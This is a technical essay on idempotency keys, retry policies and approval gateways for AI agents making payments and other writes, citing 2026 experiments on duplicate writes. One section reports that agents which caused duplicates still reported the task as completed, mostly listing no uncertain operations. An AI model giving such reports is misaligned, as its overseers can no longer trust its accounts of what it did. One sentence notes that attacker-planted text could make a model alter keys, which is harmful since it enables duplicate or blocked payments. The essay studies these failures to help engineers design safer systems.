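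The method stops working when part of the write's effect is outside the service's own database. *Implementing Stripe-like Idempotency Keys in Postgres* treats changes to that database as the easier case, since a database transaction can't include a charge made by another company. Suppose a shop's server sends a charge request to a card processor and crashes before it records the response. The record stays "pending" whether or not the customer has paid, so retrying could charge the customer twice. AWS suggests placing a lock as soon as a request arrives. This holds back simultaneous copies of the request, but someone still has to decide what to do when the lock expires.

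A gateway in front of an agent has the same problem. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* recommends that agents check a store of earlier results before each write and record the new result afterward. If a crash happens after the write but before the result is recorded, the next check won't find it. AWS also recommends passing the key to any outside service that supports keys. The gateway can then safely resend the charge after a crash, because the card processor recognizes it as a repeat.

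If the outside service does not support idempotency keys, a database operation that rejects a second insert of the same order number can sometimes prevent a duplicate write. Otherwise the gateway has to disable retries or query the service to find out whether the write took effect, and the result of that query can be misleading.

### What a repeated request gets back

Featonby prefers that a service answer a repeated request with a response that has the same meaning as the original one, rather than an error such as "resource already exists". Returning an error would also avoid a duplicate, but the caller wouldn't know whether its own earlier attempt or somebody else had created the resource. When a caller repeats a request to launch an EC2 instance, the response describes the same instance, though its status may have changed from "pending" to "running". If someone has since shut the instance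 down, the status is "terminated", and EC2 doesn't launch a replacement.

Repeats are harder to handle when the first request failed. In version 1 of Stripe's API, which still includes most of its functions, Stripe stores the first response and returns it for every repeat, even if it was a 500 error, according to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*. If the request failed before execution began, for example because a parameter was invalid, Stripe stores nothing, so the caller can fix the request and try again. In version 2, Stripe responds to a repeat by trying to finish the failed work without duplicating side effects, and returns an updated response.

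The IETF draft has moved in a similar direction. Its previous version, *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025), had the service return the completed operation's result, whether success or error. Version 08 instead calls for a response consistent with "the request being completed according to the user's intent". This wording allows for finishing failed work but is vaguer about what a caller should expect, and the draft lists it as still open for discussion.

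The stored 500 error is particularly hazardous for agents because a payment may have gone through even though every retry returns the same error, and a model that keeps reading "server error" may well try again with a new key. Stripe tells callers not to use a new key until they have found out what happened by retrieving the object or checking Stripe's notifications of completed events. A runtime should enforce this by refusing to send a call with a new key until then.

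The runtime also needs to tell errors apart. AWS advises treating a duplicate-request error after a retry as success, because it usually means the first attempt worked. But in the IETF draft, a 409 error means the first attempt hasn't finished, and a 422 error means the arguments have changed. If the runtime treated either one as success, the agent could report a payment that the bank hadn't made.

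### How long a key lasts

Suppose a payment to the plumber times out at 5 p.m. on Friday, the runtime crashes, and someone restarts it at 9 a.m. on Monday. The retry carries the right key but arrives 64 hours after the original request. Version 1 of Stripe's API may delete a key once it is 24 hours old, and a request with a deleted key runs as a new one, so the plumber could be paid twice, for a total of €960.

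Version 2 of Stripe's API recognizes a repeat for 30 days, according to *API v2 overview*, so it would catch this one. Amazon Pay stores keys indefinitely. Featonby writes that AWS keeps the record for an EC2 instance for the life of the instance, plus a period in which late requests might still arrive. *Idempotency*, from the payment company Checkout.com, gives a default of 24 hours for real payments but only 120 seconds in the test environment. A developer who tests a retry there after five minutes will produce a duplicate that the real service would have prevented.

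The runtime should save the time of the first attempt with the key and stop retrying before the service's time limit. Stripe's limit is 24 hours. If that passes without an answer, Stripe advises callers in its documentation to find out what happened before retrying with either the old key or a new one. The limit matters more for agents than for an ordinary web shop, because an agent's task can stall for days waiting for an approver.

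Keeping keys for longer has a drawback if they can recur. If a workflow system starts numbering its runs from 1 again after a reinstallation, step 4 of run 12 could produce a key that the service has already stored. The service would then return the old result or an error instead of making the new payment. Long random keys avoid this problem because they practically never recur.

### Where the key comes from

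An intent here is something meant to happen once, such as this month's payment to the plumber. Every attempt at the same intent must carry the same key, and separate intents must carry different keys. The table shows how four kinds of key meet these requirements.

| Source of the key | Retry after a crash | Retry that the model has reworded | Two identical writes, both intended |
|---|---|---|---|
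| Random, generated for each attempt | Runs twice | Runs twice | Both run |
| Random, saved before the first attempt | Runs once | Runs once if the runtime links it to the saved intent | Both run |
| Hash of the arguments | Runs once | Runs twice | Only one runs |
| Workflow run and step | Runs once if the step keeps its number | Runs once if the step keeps its number | Both run if they are separate steps |

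A key made by hashing the arguments can't distinguish a retry from a deliberate second request with the same arguments, although it has the advantage that nobody has to save anything. Featonby notes that two identical requests to create a database table are probably duplicates, while a customer may want two identical EC2 instances. AWS therefore prefers an identifier that the caller supplies. This identifier also appears in the logs, so the customer can trace a resource to the request that created it.

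Developers can create the key by hashing only the fields that define the intent. Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, propose that each tool declare a list of these fields, and an AWS library lets developers choose which part of a request to hash. If a refund tool's list contains the order number but not the message to the customer, rewording the message no longer changes the key. Two separate refunds for one order would still be treated as one, so the list would also need the returned item's number or the complaint number.

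A key can be built from the workflow instead of the call's arguments. The blog post on tianpan.co suggests combining the run, the step and the tool, as in `run-118:step-4:refund`. The same refund at step 7 gets a different key, and so does step 4 of tomorrow's run. This suits a fixed workflow well, but in an agent's open-ended session, the runtime may number the tool calls in order. If call 4 times out and the model tries again, the retry becomes call 5 and gets a new key. The runtime therefore needs something other than the call number to match call 5 to the original step.

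AWS's guidance for agents combines two of these sources by hashing the workflow's identifier, the type of task and the request body. Including the workflow's identifier gives two customers' otherwise identical requests different keys, but a reworded retry also gets a new key because the body is in the hash. The same guidance warns against creating random identifiers at retry time. AWS's documentation on resumable workflows does recommend a random key, but there the program generates the key in a separate step and saves it, so later attempts reuse it.

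### A published formula with a time bucket

Mansoor and colleagues construct the key as

k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)

A time bucket is a fixed interval, such as one hour, in which every moment has the same label. It lets an agent make the same payment again next month without reusing the old key.

Suppose the buckets are one hour long, and an agent sends the plumber's payment at 11:59:58. It gets no reply and tries again at 12:00:03. If the software computes the key anew, the inputs are

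```
11:59:58   agent-7, pay, {"payee": "plumber", "eur": 480}, 11:00–12:00
12:00:03   agent-7, pay, {"payee": "plumber", "eur": 480}, 12:00–13:00
```

The hashes differ, so the bank makes both payments, although the attempts were only five seconds apart.

The formula can also fail by giving two separate writes the same key. Suppose a customer receives two damaged lamps, and the agent requests a $20 refund for each, one at 2:10 p.m. and the other at 2:30. If the payload contains only the customer and the amount, both requests have the same key. When the service receives the second request, it returns the result of the first without issuing another refund. The agent reports two refunds, but the customer receives only $20 of the $40 owed.

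A different bucket length can't fix both faults. If a write falls at a random point in a bucket of length B, the chance that another write t later falls in the same bucket is

P = max(0, 1 − t/B)

This chance should be 1 for a retry and 0 for a separate refund. The table applies the formula to three bucket lengths.

| Bucket | Retry after 5 seconds runs twice | Retry after 10 minutes runs twice | Second refund after 20 minutes disappears |
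|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 8.3% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 0.14% | 16.7% | 66.7% |
| 1 day | 0.006% | 0.7% | 98.6% |

Longer buckets block more retries but also more intended writes. A bucket works well only if every retry comes soon and identical intended writes are always much further apart, as with a monthly rent payment. An agent that may resume after a crash and also issues small refunds all afternoon doesn't meet that condition.

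In Mansoor and colleagues' algorithm, the tool wrapper receives the key once and uses it for both the original attempt and the retry, so crossing the midnight or noon boundary does no harm within one wrapped call. The boundary causes duplicates when a restarted process or a new tool call from the model makes the wrapper compute the key again. Saving the first key would prevent the double payment to the plumber but not the missing refund, because the two refunds had identical inputs. Adding an item number to the payload would distinguish the refunds without the bucket.

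### Why the runtime should create the key

The runtime is best placed to create the key because it handled the earlier attempts and can save data outside the model's context. When the model requests a new payment, the runtime generates a random key and saves it with the exact call before sending anything to the bank. The HTTP client, the tool wrapper and any restarted process then use the saved key.

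A model could generate a key as one of the tool's arguments, but it would have to copy the same string exactly after every error. In a long session, the software may drop the string when it compresses the conversation, much as OpenClaw lost Yue's instruction to confirm. Text planted by an attacker could also cause the model to change the key, which would allow a duplicate, or to reuse an old one, which could block a legitimate payment. Pan and Hou's design has the caller supply the key, which is sound as long as the caller is the runtime.

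After a timeout, the runtime should keep the intent open. If the model then requests the same payment in slightly different words, the runtime can resend the saved call with its original key and discard the new version. If the model has changed the amount, the runtime has to confirm that the original payment failed and isn't still running before it treats the corrected call as a new intent with a new key.

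It isn't always clear whether a call is a retry. A second $20 refund, requested while the first is unresolved, might be for the other lamp. The model's context may show which lamp it is for, so a field for the order or item gives the runtime something better than wording to compare. If that doesn't settle it, the post on tianpan.co suggests measuring how similar the two calls are in meaning and asking for confirmation above roughly 0.85 to 0.9, where 1 is the closest match. It attributes these values to practitioners and gives no measurements, so they are only a starting point. A person can usually tell easily whether a refund is a duplicate if the confirmation card shows both refunds.

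This check can also catch an agent that decides to send the same email at two different points in its plan. Neither call is a retry, so the runtime would normally give each its own key, and the service would send the email twice.

An idempotency key keeps a payment from happening twice, but it can't stop a wrong payment, and reusing the key can block the correction. Suppose the bank reverses a payment that went to the wrong account, and the runtime sends the corrected details under the old key. The bank rejects the request because the arguments have changed. The correction needs a new key and, if the payment required approval, a new approval too.

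## Duplicate writes with and without keys

Some services don't accept idempotency keys. When a write to one of them times out, the agent needs another way to find out whether the write took effect. It can query the service to check (a read-back), wait, or ask a person. Several experiments from 2026 measured how well these substitutes work.

### The LIMBO experiment

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran the largest of these experiments in LIMBO, a simulated workplace with six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Agents carried out twelve kinds of task, such as announcing a release on two platforms, opening a ticket and emailing a summary. Every instruction ended with a request that each action happen exactly once.

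In almost every run, the simulator interfered with one write in one of twelve ways. Four were timeouts, in which the service never executed the write, executed it but lost the reply, executed it 90 seconds after the request, or executed it between 40 seconds and two hours after. The last two are late commits, writes that take effect after the caller has stopped waiting. In two other faults, the service returned a 500 error, either before or after executing the write. A batch could also stop halfway. Under redelivery, the network delivered one request twice, and the agent saw only a success message. In the other four faults, the service clearly refused the request, for example because of a rate limit, and executed nothing.

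Li tested nine models from five companies in a minimal agent runtime, and some of them also in three production runtimes (GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI). The tests comprised 25,930 episodes, each a single run of one task. A program graded every episode against a ledger of committed effects. A double charge counted as a duplicate even if the agent later refunded it. An episode counted as an exactly-once success if the agent finished the task without repeating an effect or damaging other records.

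Li injected the faults, so the duplicate rates show how agents respond to a fault, not how often duplicates happen in ordinary use.

### Why a read-back can't settle every timeout

Li proves that an agent can't always avoid duplicates by checking before it resends. The proof compares two cases after a write times out at time t₀, one in which the service never executes the request and one in which it executes the request δ seconds later. It assumes that the service accepts no idempotency key, that every request the service executes creates something new, and that reads lag behind writes by up to λ seconds.

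Suppose a recovery policy always completes the task in the first situation within T seconds of the timeout. It can do this only by resending the write, which it must do by t₀ + T. If δ is greater than T + λ in the second situation, every reply and read up to t₀ + T is the same as in the first, because the original request hasn't executed yet. The policy therefore resends here too, and when the original request executes, the write has happened twice.

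For example, if an agent always finishes within ten minutes and reads lag by two, a request that executes after thirteen minutes produces a duplicate. If a policy sometimes gives up, and so completes the task in the first situation only 60% of the time, it still causes a duplicate in the second at least 60% of the time.

A published limit on the delay would solve this. If the service guarantees that every request executes within Δ seconds or not at all, the agent can get a final result by waiting until t₀ + Δ + λ before it reads. Li notes that few services document such a limit.

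A second proof shows that a key is enough to make a write take effect exactly once, provided that the service executes each key at most once, returns the original result for repeats, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. The agent resends the request with the same key until the service acknowledges it, so the write takes effect at least once, and the shared key prevents it from taking effect again. This works whether the first request never ran, ran without a reply, ran halfway, arrived twice or is still on its way.

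In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) turn the same reasoning into a rule for a single retry. Resending is justified if a valid key protects it, or if the evidence proves that the first attempt ended without an effect and can't commit later. A read that returns "not found" usually doesn't prove this, because the first attempt may still be running or may have committed without being visible yet. Liu and colleagues count resending without a key on that evidence as unjustified, even if it causes no duplicate.

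### Which faults agents handled well

The table shows how often each model caused a duplicate in the minimal runtime. The second column combines lost replies, 500 errors after the write had run, and half-finished batches, all of which an immediate read-back can resolve.

| Model | Read-back resolves the fault | Late commit | Redelivery | Exactly-once success, all faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% | 79% |
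| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% | 77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 74% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% | 69% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 75% | 71% |
| MAI-Code-1.1 Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% | 85% | 51% |

Li treats the first six as frontier models, meaning the most capable available. After a lost reply, they caused a duplicate in 0.5% of episodes, because they nearly always read back and found that the write had succeeded. After a misleading 500 error, the rate was 8%. MAI-Code-1.1 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini had rates of 18% and 47% for the same two faults. Li leaves GPT-4.1 out of the combined figures because it completed only 87% of its planned episodes.

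The same six models caused duplicates in 56% of episodes with a late commit. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish a LinkedIn post, and the request timed out. The agent listed the recent posts, didn't find its own, and published it again. The original request then went through, 90 seconds after the agent sent it. In the same task, GPT-6 Astra asked the on-call operator for help, and only one post appeared.

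Waiting before resending didn't prevent duplicates. All 123 late-commit episodes in which the agent waited at least a minute and then resent the write ended in a duplicate. Nearly all involved a service whose reads lag behind its writes. An email that leaves 90 seconds after the request can take another two minutes to appear in the Sent folder, so a search in the first three and a half minutes may find nothing. The agents waited the documented two minutes after the error but didn't allow for the unknown delay before the email left. Of the 84 episodes in which agents never resent the write, about 1% ended in a duplicate.

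Redelivery led to duplicates in 74% of the frontier models' episodes. The agent saw a success message, so it had no reason to check. Whether a duplicate occurred depended on whether the write was safe to repeat, which explains why eight of the nine models have almost the same duplicate rate.

Li also estimated how much of the predictable variation in duplicates came from the model and how much from the service's contract, meaning what the service guarantees about keys and reads. The choice of model accounted for 53% of this variation when a read-back could resolve the fault. When it couldn't, the model accounted for only 8% and the contract for 81%. A better model therefore helps much more with lost replies than with late commits.

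These agents had an explicit reminder to act exactly once. When Li removed the reminder for six models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a read-back resolves, and from 58% to 71% for late commits. Most of the first increase came from the weaker models. Users rarely add such a reminder, so the duplicate rates in the table are probably lower than they would be in ordinary use.

### When a way to check is worse than none

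Frontier models had a duplicate rate of 13% on writes they couldn't read back, compared with 28% where a read shows the current state and 31% where reads lag. Agents turned to the operator in 87% of episodes where they had no way to check a write. When they could check, they usually did, and then trusted the result even though it couldn't include a write still in progress.

This finding rests on a single operation. Posting to X was the only write without a read-back, so something else about those posts could have affected the result. The simulated operator also looked up what had really happened and always answered truthfully after fifteen minutes, whereas a real operator who checks the same Sent folder as the agent learns nothing new. In a separate test across several kinds of write, the duplicate rate was 26% when the operator never answered and 28% when the operator did, so silence didn't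 push agents into resending.

Removing read-backs because of this would be a mistake, since they protect agents after a lost reply. Developers can make them safer by documenting how far they lag. When Li deleted this documentation from the tool descriptions, the duplicate rate rose from 22% to 34%. Adding a warning that a write wasn't safe to repeat made no clear difference.

### Adding keys to every write

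In LIMBO, only charges and Mastodon posts accepted an idempotency key at first. Li then added a key parameter to every other write that wasn't already safe to repeat and described it to the agents, changing nothing else. Across four models, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%.

| Fault | Duplicates with the original services | Duplicates with keys on every write |
|---|---|---|
| Reply lost | 9% | 4% |
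| 500 error after the write ran | 21% | 6% |
| Late commit | 61% | 9% |
| Batch stopped halfway | 25% | 0% |
| Redelivery | 74% | 7% |

Nobody had to tell the agents to use the keys. They attached one in 98% of episodes with a fault.

The remaining late-commit duplicates occurred because agents had left out or changed keys. Agents retried a write with its original key in 432 cases, none of which produced a duplicate. In 56 cases, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these produced duplicates. In two cases, the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both writes happened twice. A key added on the retry can't prevent a duplicate, because the service can't connect the retry to the first attempt.

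A model can also choose the wrong key. Liu and colleagues gave three models a timed-out request, its valid key and a clear statement of the service's rules, then added a second, useless key to the prompt. When the prompt called this a "candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions. It used the useless key in 11 and left the request unresolved in 19. Luna chose correctly 39 times when the prompt called it an "alternative key string". The stronger GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time under both descriptions. The tests used four invented tasks with reasoning switched off, so Luna might do better in normal use. A runtime that saves the key and attaches it to every attempt doesn't rely on the model to choose the key.

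Li tested such a layer, a guard of under 200 lines between the agent and the services. It attaches a key wherever the service accepts one. Before an identical retry, it reads back from the service to check whether the first write went through, allowing for the documented lag. If it can't check, it blocks the retry and prompts the model to escalate. With this guard and keys on every write, exactly-once success reached 99%. The guard still let through duplicates in 7% of late-commit episodes. Li suggests that a runtime should also replace any key the model supplies on a retry with the original one.

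### Waiting compared with keys

If a service accepts no key, a runtime can delay each retry for a fixed time, then read back to check whether the original write committed. Li first tested this with late commits that always took 90 seconds. Holding a retry until 60 seconds after the original request, plus the read lag, gave 43% exactly-once success. Holding it for 120 seconds gave 99%, compared with 93% for keys and the guard in the same test. Waiting works very well when the commit delay is short and the runtime knows its upper limit.

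In a second test, the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, and the runtime didn't know that range.

| Policy | Exactly-once success | Simulated minutes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No special measure | 34% | 2.8 |
| Wait 5 minutes, then read | 67% | 6.1 |
| Wait 15 minutes, then read | 71% | 14.3 |
| Wait 1 hour, then read | 84% | 49.9 |
| Keys on every write, attached by the agent | 92% | 0.9 |
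| Keys on every write, attached by the guard | 94% | 1.5 |

Li drew the delays so that each doubling of the delay was equally likely. Under that rule, the chance that a wait of Δ seconds is long enough is

P = ln(Δ/40) / ln(7200/40)

A one-hour wait covers 87% of such delays in theory, and it covered 82% of those in the experiment. To cover 99%, the runtime would have to wait about 1 hour and 54 minutes before every uncertain retry. Even a policy that had access to pending requests, and so waited exactly as long as necessary, took 19.5 minutes per episode.

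Li chose this distribution without measurements from real services, and a different distribution would change the 84%. The gap in time depends less on the distribution, because a runtime that waits has to allow for the slowest request it is meant to cover, while one with a key can resend immediately.

### Retries and promises in the runtime

Many client libraries resend a failed request automatically, without reporting the first failure to the model. When Li simulated this with up to three keyless retries after a timeout or server error, exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%. Frontier models handle a lost reply well because they check whether the write went through after a timeout, but an automatic retry hides the timeout from them. Developers should therefore turn off automatic retries for any write that has no key and isn't safe to repeat.

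A runtime can also do harm if its messages overstate the protection it provides. With the original services, most of which accepted no key, Li's guard told the model that it would check before any identical retry. GPT-6 Sol then escalated less after late commits (in 3% of episodes instead of 12%) and used check-and-retry more (88% instead of 59%). The guard's check couldn't see pending requests either, so the duplicate rate after late commits rose from 50% to 71%. Li recommends attaching keys silently, or telling the model that the outcome is unknown without claiming to resolve it.

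MAI-Code-1.1 Flash, the weakest of the four models in this test, gained the most from the guard. Its exactly-once success rate over all faults rose from 59% to 76%, close to the level of the frontier models.

Without keys, no runtime could have done much better. Li gave one version of the guard full information about every pending request, and it still reached only 87%. Nearly all its remaining duplicates came from redelivery to services that accepted no key. Duplicate rates differed little between the minimal runtime and the three production ones, ranging from 26% to 30%. When every write accepted a key, GPT-5.6 Sol's duplicate rate fell to zero in all four runtimes, from between 35% and 37%.

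### Two smaller experiments on checking before a retry

Mansoor and colleagues had earlier tested a wrapper that reads back after an unclear result and resends only if the write is missing. Their check can return "true", "false" or "unknown", and the wrapper doesn't resend on "unknown". The check also compares every required field, because an invoice record may exist without its amount.

The experiment tested one model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, on two simulated tasks at three fault levels, with and without the wrapper. There were 25 runs per combination, for 300 in all. One task was to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message. At the highest fault level, 72% of runs without the wrapper produced a duplicate, compared with 20% with it, and task success rose from 64% to 100%. In the other task, recording an invoice, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 76% to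 20%. The differences at lower fault levels were in the same direction, though two of the six comparisons narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The comparison is biased toward the wrapper because the researchers told the unprotected agent to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. Li rebuilt the wrapper and compared it with agents that had no such instruction. The wrapper made almost no difference for the three frontier models and raised MAI-Code-1.1 Flash only from 59% to 62%. Those models already check on their own, and the wrapper can't detect a late commit any better than they can.

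In a separate run of the customer task, Mansoor and colleagues tried a version of the wrapper that checked but never retried. It caused duplicates in about 20% of runs, compared with 28% for the full wrapper and 42% with no check, and it completed at least as many tasks as the full wrapper. Most of the benefit therefore came from the check, and each retry created another chance of a fault.

Sun's *Did It Happen?* (2026) tests how agents decide whether to retry a write after a timeout. According to Li, Sun built pairs of software tasks from 81 templates. The agent saw the same timeout in both tasks of a pair, but the write had taken effect in only one. An agent that always retries does well on one task and causes a duplicate in the other, so it can't score well overall. The five models retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status query or a stable key. Sun didn't test lagging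 reads or half-finished writes, where a status query is least reliable.

Li used the same kind of pairs to confirm that LIMBO did not reveal to agents whether a write had taken effect. After a timeout, agents took the same first step in 87% of pairs that differed only in whether the write had taken effect. Two runs of an identical situation matched no more often than that.

Li used simulated services, as did Mansoor and colleagues. Li modeled the services on documented practice, such as Stripe's rules for keys, but these studies did not measure how often real services commit late or receive a request twice. If late commits are rare at a particular bank, reading back before each retry may be enough for its customers. LIMBO's longest task had only about ten writes, so an agent that works for days has many more chances to encounter a fault.

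### What agents report afterward

In LIMBO, each agent ended with a report stating the task's status and any operations it was unsure about. Among 1,279 episodes in the main experiment that contained a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed in 90%. In 80%, it also listed no uncertain operations, so someone who read only the report would have had no reason to look for a second charge.

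Many of these agents had no way of knowing about the duplicate. After a redelivery, the service had confirmed a single successful write, and the agent reported that. An agent that sent a post again after a timeout had more reason to suspect a duplicate, since it knew that the first request might still be pending. Li found no sign that agents took more care when a mistake would be permanent. They repeated an irreversible write, such as an email, without checking in 9.6% of episodes, and a reversible one in 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

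A runtime handles every request, so it can add this part of the report without relying on the agent. It can list the writes that timed out and show whether each outcome has since been confirmed.

### When a service accepts no key

Some services also offer an operation that is safe to repeat. LIMBO's database had one operation that inserted a new row on every call and another that updated the row if it already existed. Frontier models never caused a duplicate with the second kind of write.

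If there is no such operation, the runtime needs to know the service's maximum delays. Suppose a bank guarantees that it executes a payment within ten minutes or drops it, and its list of transactions lags by up to two minutes. The runtime sends a €480 payment to the plumber at 2:00 p.m. and gets no reply. It reads the list at 2:12 and resends the payment only if the first one is missing. A read at 2:05 is conclusive only if it finds the payment, because a missing payment could still appear by 2:12.

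AWS recommends storing the results of earlier requests. This can keep two parallel retries from both creating a record, but it can't show whether a request that timed out took effect at the bank.

If the bank publishes no limit, the runtime should mark the payment's status as unknown and continue with work that doesn't depend on it. A person then has to determine the status with better evidence than the agent had, for example by asking the bank whether the request is still pending.

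An agent can refund a double charge, but it can't unsend a duplicate email. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, also point out that the correction is another write, which can time out like the first. They built a controller that tracks every state of the world consistent with the evidence so far. It rejects any action that would cause new harm, such as a duplicate, in any of those states. A planner then recommends one of the remaining actions, such as reading again, waiting, continuing with another part of the task or handing the task to a person.

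In 58 matched cases with two locally run models, agents given these recommendations reached 30 completions that the evidence could confirm, compared with 9 for agents without them. The controller screened every action in both groups, so the difference came from the advice. Giving that advice may not require an elaborate planner. When Zhu and colleagues let programs make the decisions instead of language models, three simpler methods did as well as the planner, with 28 confirmed completions in 37 cases. All of them had a list of every delay and failure that could occur, which real services seldom provide.

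None of these measures prevents redelivery, because the second copy arrives without any action by the agent. The company can only look for these duplicates afterward by comparing the bank's transactions with its own list of intended payments.

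## One write path with all three safeguards

A gateway that combines the three safeguards has to keep them from interfering with each other. A successful write changes the data that its preflight recorded, so if the reply gets lost, the retry looks like a write whose approval has gone stale. A single-use approval causes a similar problem, because the first attempt has already used it up. The gateway can handle both problems by saving one record for each intent and consulting it before running any other check.

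### States, identifiers and records

The record is always in one of nine states. The list below shows which states can follow each one. Confirmed, refused and expired are final.

```
proposed           -> preflighted, refused
preflighted        -> awaiting approval, approved, refused
awaiting approval  -> approved, preflighted, refused, expired
approved           -> dispatched, preflighted, refused, expired
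dispatched         -> confirmed, refused, outcome unknown
outcome unknown    -> dispatched, confirmed, refused
```

A write goes straight from preflighted to approved if the policy or a standing grant allows it. It returns to preflighted if its expected effect changes. It can expire only before dispatch, because money may have moved after that. A dispatched write ends as refused only if the service clearly rejects it.

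| State | New identifier | What the gateway saves |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Intent identifier, idempotency key, request digest | The exact call and the task it came from |
| Preflighted | Impact digest | The impact record and the version of the data behind it |
| Awaiting approval | Approval identifier and nonce | The card, the approver and the expiry time |
| Approved | The approver's signature | The decision, its time and both digests |
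| Dispatched | Attempt number | That this intent has used the approval, and when the service may delete the key |
| Outcome unknown | None | The error and the results of any read-backs |
| Confirmed | The service's transaction number | The result and the execution receipt |
| Refused | None | Who or what refused, and why |
| Expired | None | The time limit that ran out |

The runtime creates the intent identifier and the key, and the gateway saves them with the call. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) uses a similar set of identities, with one for the proposed action, one for a single-use allowance to carry it out, and one for the attempt that uses the allowance. A replacement approval shares the old allowance, so approving a refund again before dispatch can't produce two refunds. But if the agent proposes the same refund twice and each proposal gets its own allowance, the gateway treats them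 as unrelated actions. The runtime has to link them before they reach the gateway.

### A $180 refund with a lost reply

Suppose $400 of an order is refundable and an agent proposes refunding $180 for a damaged lamp. The preflight predicts that $220 will remain refundable, and a manager approves. The gateway repeats the preflight, gets the same digest, and sends the refund with its idempotency key. The payment service refunds the $180, leaving $220 as predicted, but its reply never reaches the gateway.

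What happens next depends on which check the retry meets first.

| | Preflight first | Key record first |
|---|---|---|
| What the gateway finds | $220 refundable, where the approved record has $400 | A key it has already sent, with the same request digest |
| What it does | Stops the write and prepares a new card | Resends the saved call with the same key |
| What the manager sees | A $180 refund that would leave $40 | Nothing |
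| Result | If the manager approves and the refund gets a new key, $360 refunded and $40 left | The original result, with $180 refunded and $220 left |

The mistake is hard to spot because the new card is accurate. If the manager refuses it, the customer has the right amount, but the gateway's record shows the refund as refused even though it went through. If the manager approves and the gateway reuses the old key, the service returns the original result, and the manager has only wasted some time.

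A balance can cover a repeated refund if it is at least twice the refund amount, so $400 covers a second $180 refund. A $250 refund would leave only $150, so a retry that began with the preflight would fail at that step. The agent could then tell a customer who already has the money that the refund failed.

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) produced this kind of failure in a test runtime. One operation changed a case's status only if the case still had its earlier status. When the reply was lost or delayed, three simple runtimes retried, and the target rejected every retry because the first attempt had already changed the status. The precondition prevented a second effect, but the runtimes couldn't determine what had happened.

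The UT Austin lecture's example has the same weakness. Before publishing a quiz, the program checks that the quiz is still unpublished. If the first attempt publishes it but the reply gets lost, the check fails on the retry. If the program then follows the lecture's advice and prepares a new intent, someone will be asked to approve publishing a quiz that students can already see.

Conditional writes over HTTP can fail this way too. Under the HTTP standard edited by Fielding, a server tests the precondition before it applies the request, so a retry with the old version label can fail because the first attempt succeeded. The W3C mailing-list message *Re: No validator in 200 response for conditional update* quotes an exception under which the server may report success if it has verified that the requested final state is already in place. This works for setting a credit limit, but it doesn't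 show whether the refund went through, because a balance of $220 could also result from a colleague's separate $180 refund.

### The order of checks

The example leads to four rules:

- Each intent has one key, which the runtime creates and the gateway saves before the first dispatch.
- A retry of the same call with the same key needs no new approval.
- A call with changed arguments needs a new preflight, a new approval and a new key.
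- The gateway checks the key record before it compares impact digests.

The pseudocode below applies them to a write that needs approval.

```
run(intent, call):
    record = load(intent)
    stop if SHA256(canonical(call)) != record.request_digest
    if record.state == "confirmed":  return record.receipt

    if record.state in ("dispatched", "outcome unknown"):
        read back instead if the key may have expired
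            or someone has revoked the approval
        return send(record.call, record.key, record.version)

    stop if the approval is missing, expired, revoked or used
    stop if SHA256(canonical(preflight(call))) != record.impact_digest
    in one transaction:
        mark the approval as used by this intent
        record.state = "dispatched"
    return send(record.call, record.key, record.version)
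```

A retry skips the gateway's preflight, which is a risk if the first attempt never reached the service. Suppose a colleague has meanwhile refunded $200 for the same lamp. The remaining $200 would still cover the retry, so the customer would receive $380 in total. The gateway therefore sends the original version label with every attempt. If the service recognizes the key, it returns the earlier result. Otherwise, it checks the version and rejects the refund because the balance has changed.

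This depends on the service checking the key before the version. A service that checks the version first would reject the retry in both cases, so the gateway would have to treat the rejection as an unknown outcome. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes a service that saves each request's unique identifier in the same transaction as its effect, so a retry gets the saved receipt, or can run if the first transaction failed.

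Permission can also change between attempts. Wang (2026), in *Matoi*, gives the example of a $73 refund under an $80 limit. If the amount changes to $50, the gateway has to work out the effect again. If the company lowers the limit to $40, the predicted effect is still correct, but the refund is no longer permitted. After a lost reply, Wang would have the gateway query the recorded refund without assuming that it may issue another. That caution makes sense if the limit has fallen since the first attempt, because a resend could carry out a refund that is no longer allowed. If permission still holds and the service honors the key, resending is safe and usually faster.

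### A single-use approval that survives a retry

In He and Yu's design, the gateway uses up the approval before it contacts the service, and a lost reply doesn't restore it. This prevents a second use, but it also means the gateway rejects a retry with the same approval. Restoring the approval after a timeout would allow a duplicate write, and requesting a new approval would show the manager the misleading $40 card.

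A durable record of the pending write resolves the conflict. When the gateway marks the approval as used, it saves the call and its key in the same transaction. Later attempts use that record, so nobody has to present the approval again. In *When AI Agents Commit*, a retry with the same identifiers similarly recovers the existing reservation or receipt. A replacement approval requires proof that the earlier attempt was abandoned and can no longer take effect. This requirement is meant to avoid a duplicate, but the write can stay blocked indefinitely without that proof.

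EffectMatch, Zhang and colleagues' system for checking an execution against the approved outcome, is stricter. It doesn't let a used approval authorize an automatic resend, and it treats a later retry as a new effect that needs new authority. This suits a service that accepts no keys, where a resend could issue a second refund. Zhu and colleagues point out that saving the request locally can't add deduplication that the service lacks. But if the service honors the key, a resend can't add a second effect, so another approval only gives the manager a chance to make a mistake.

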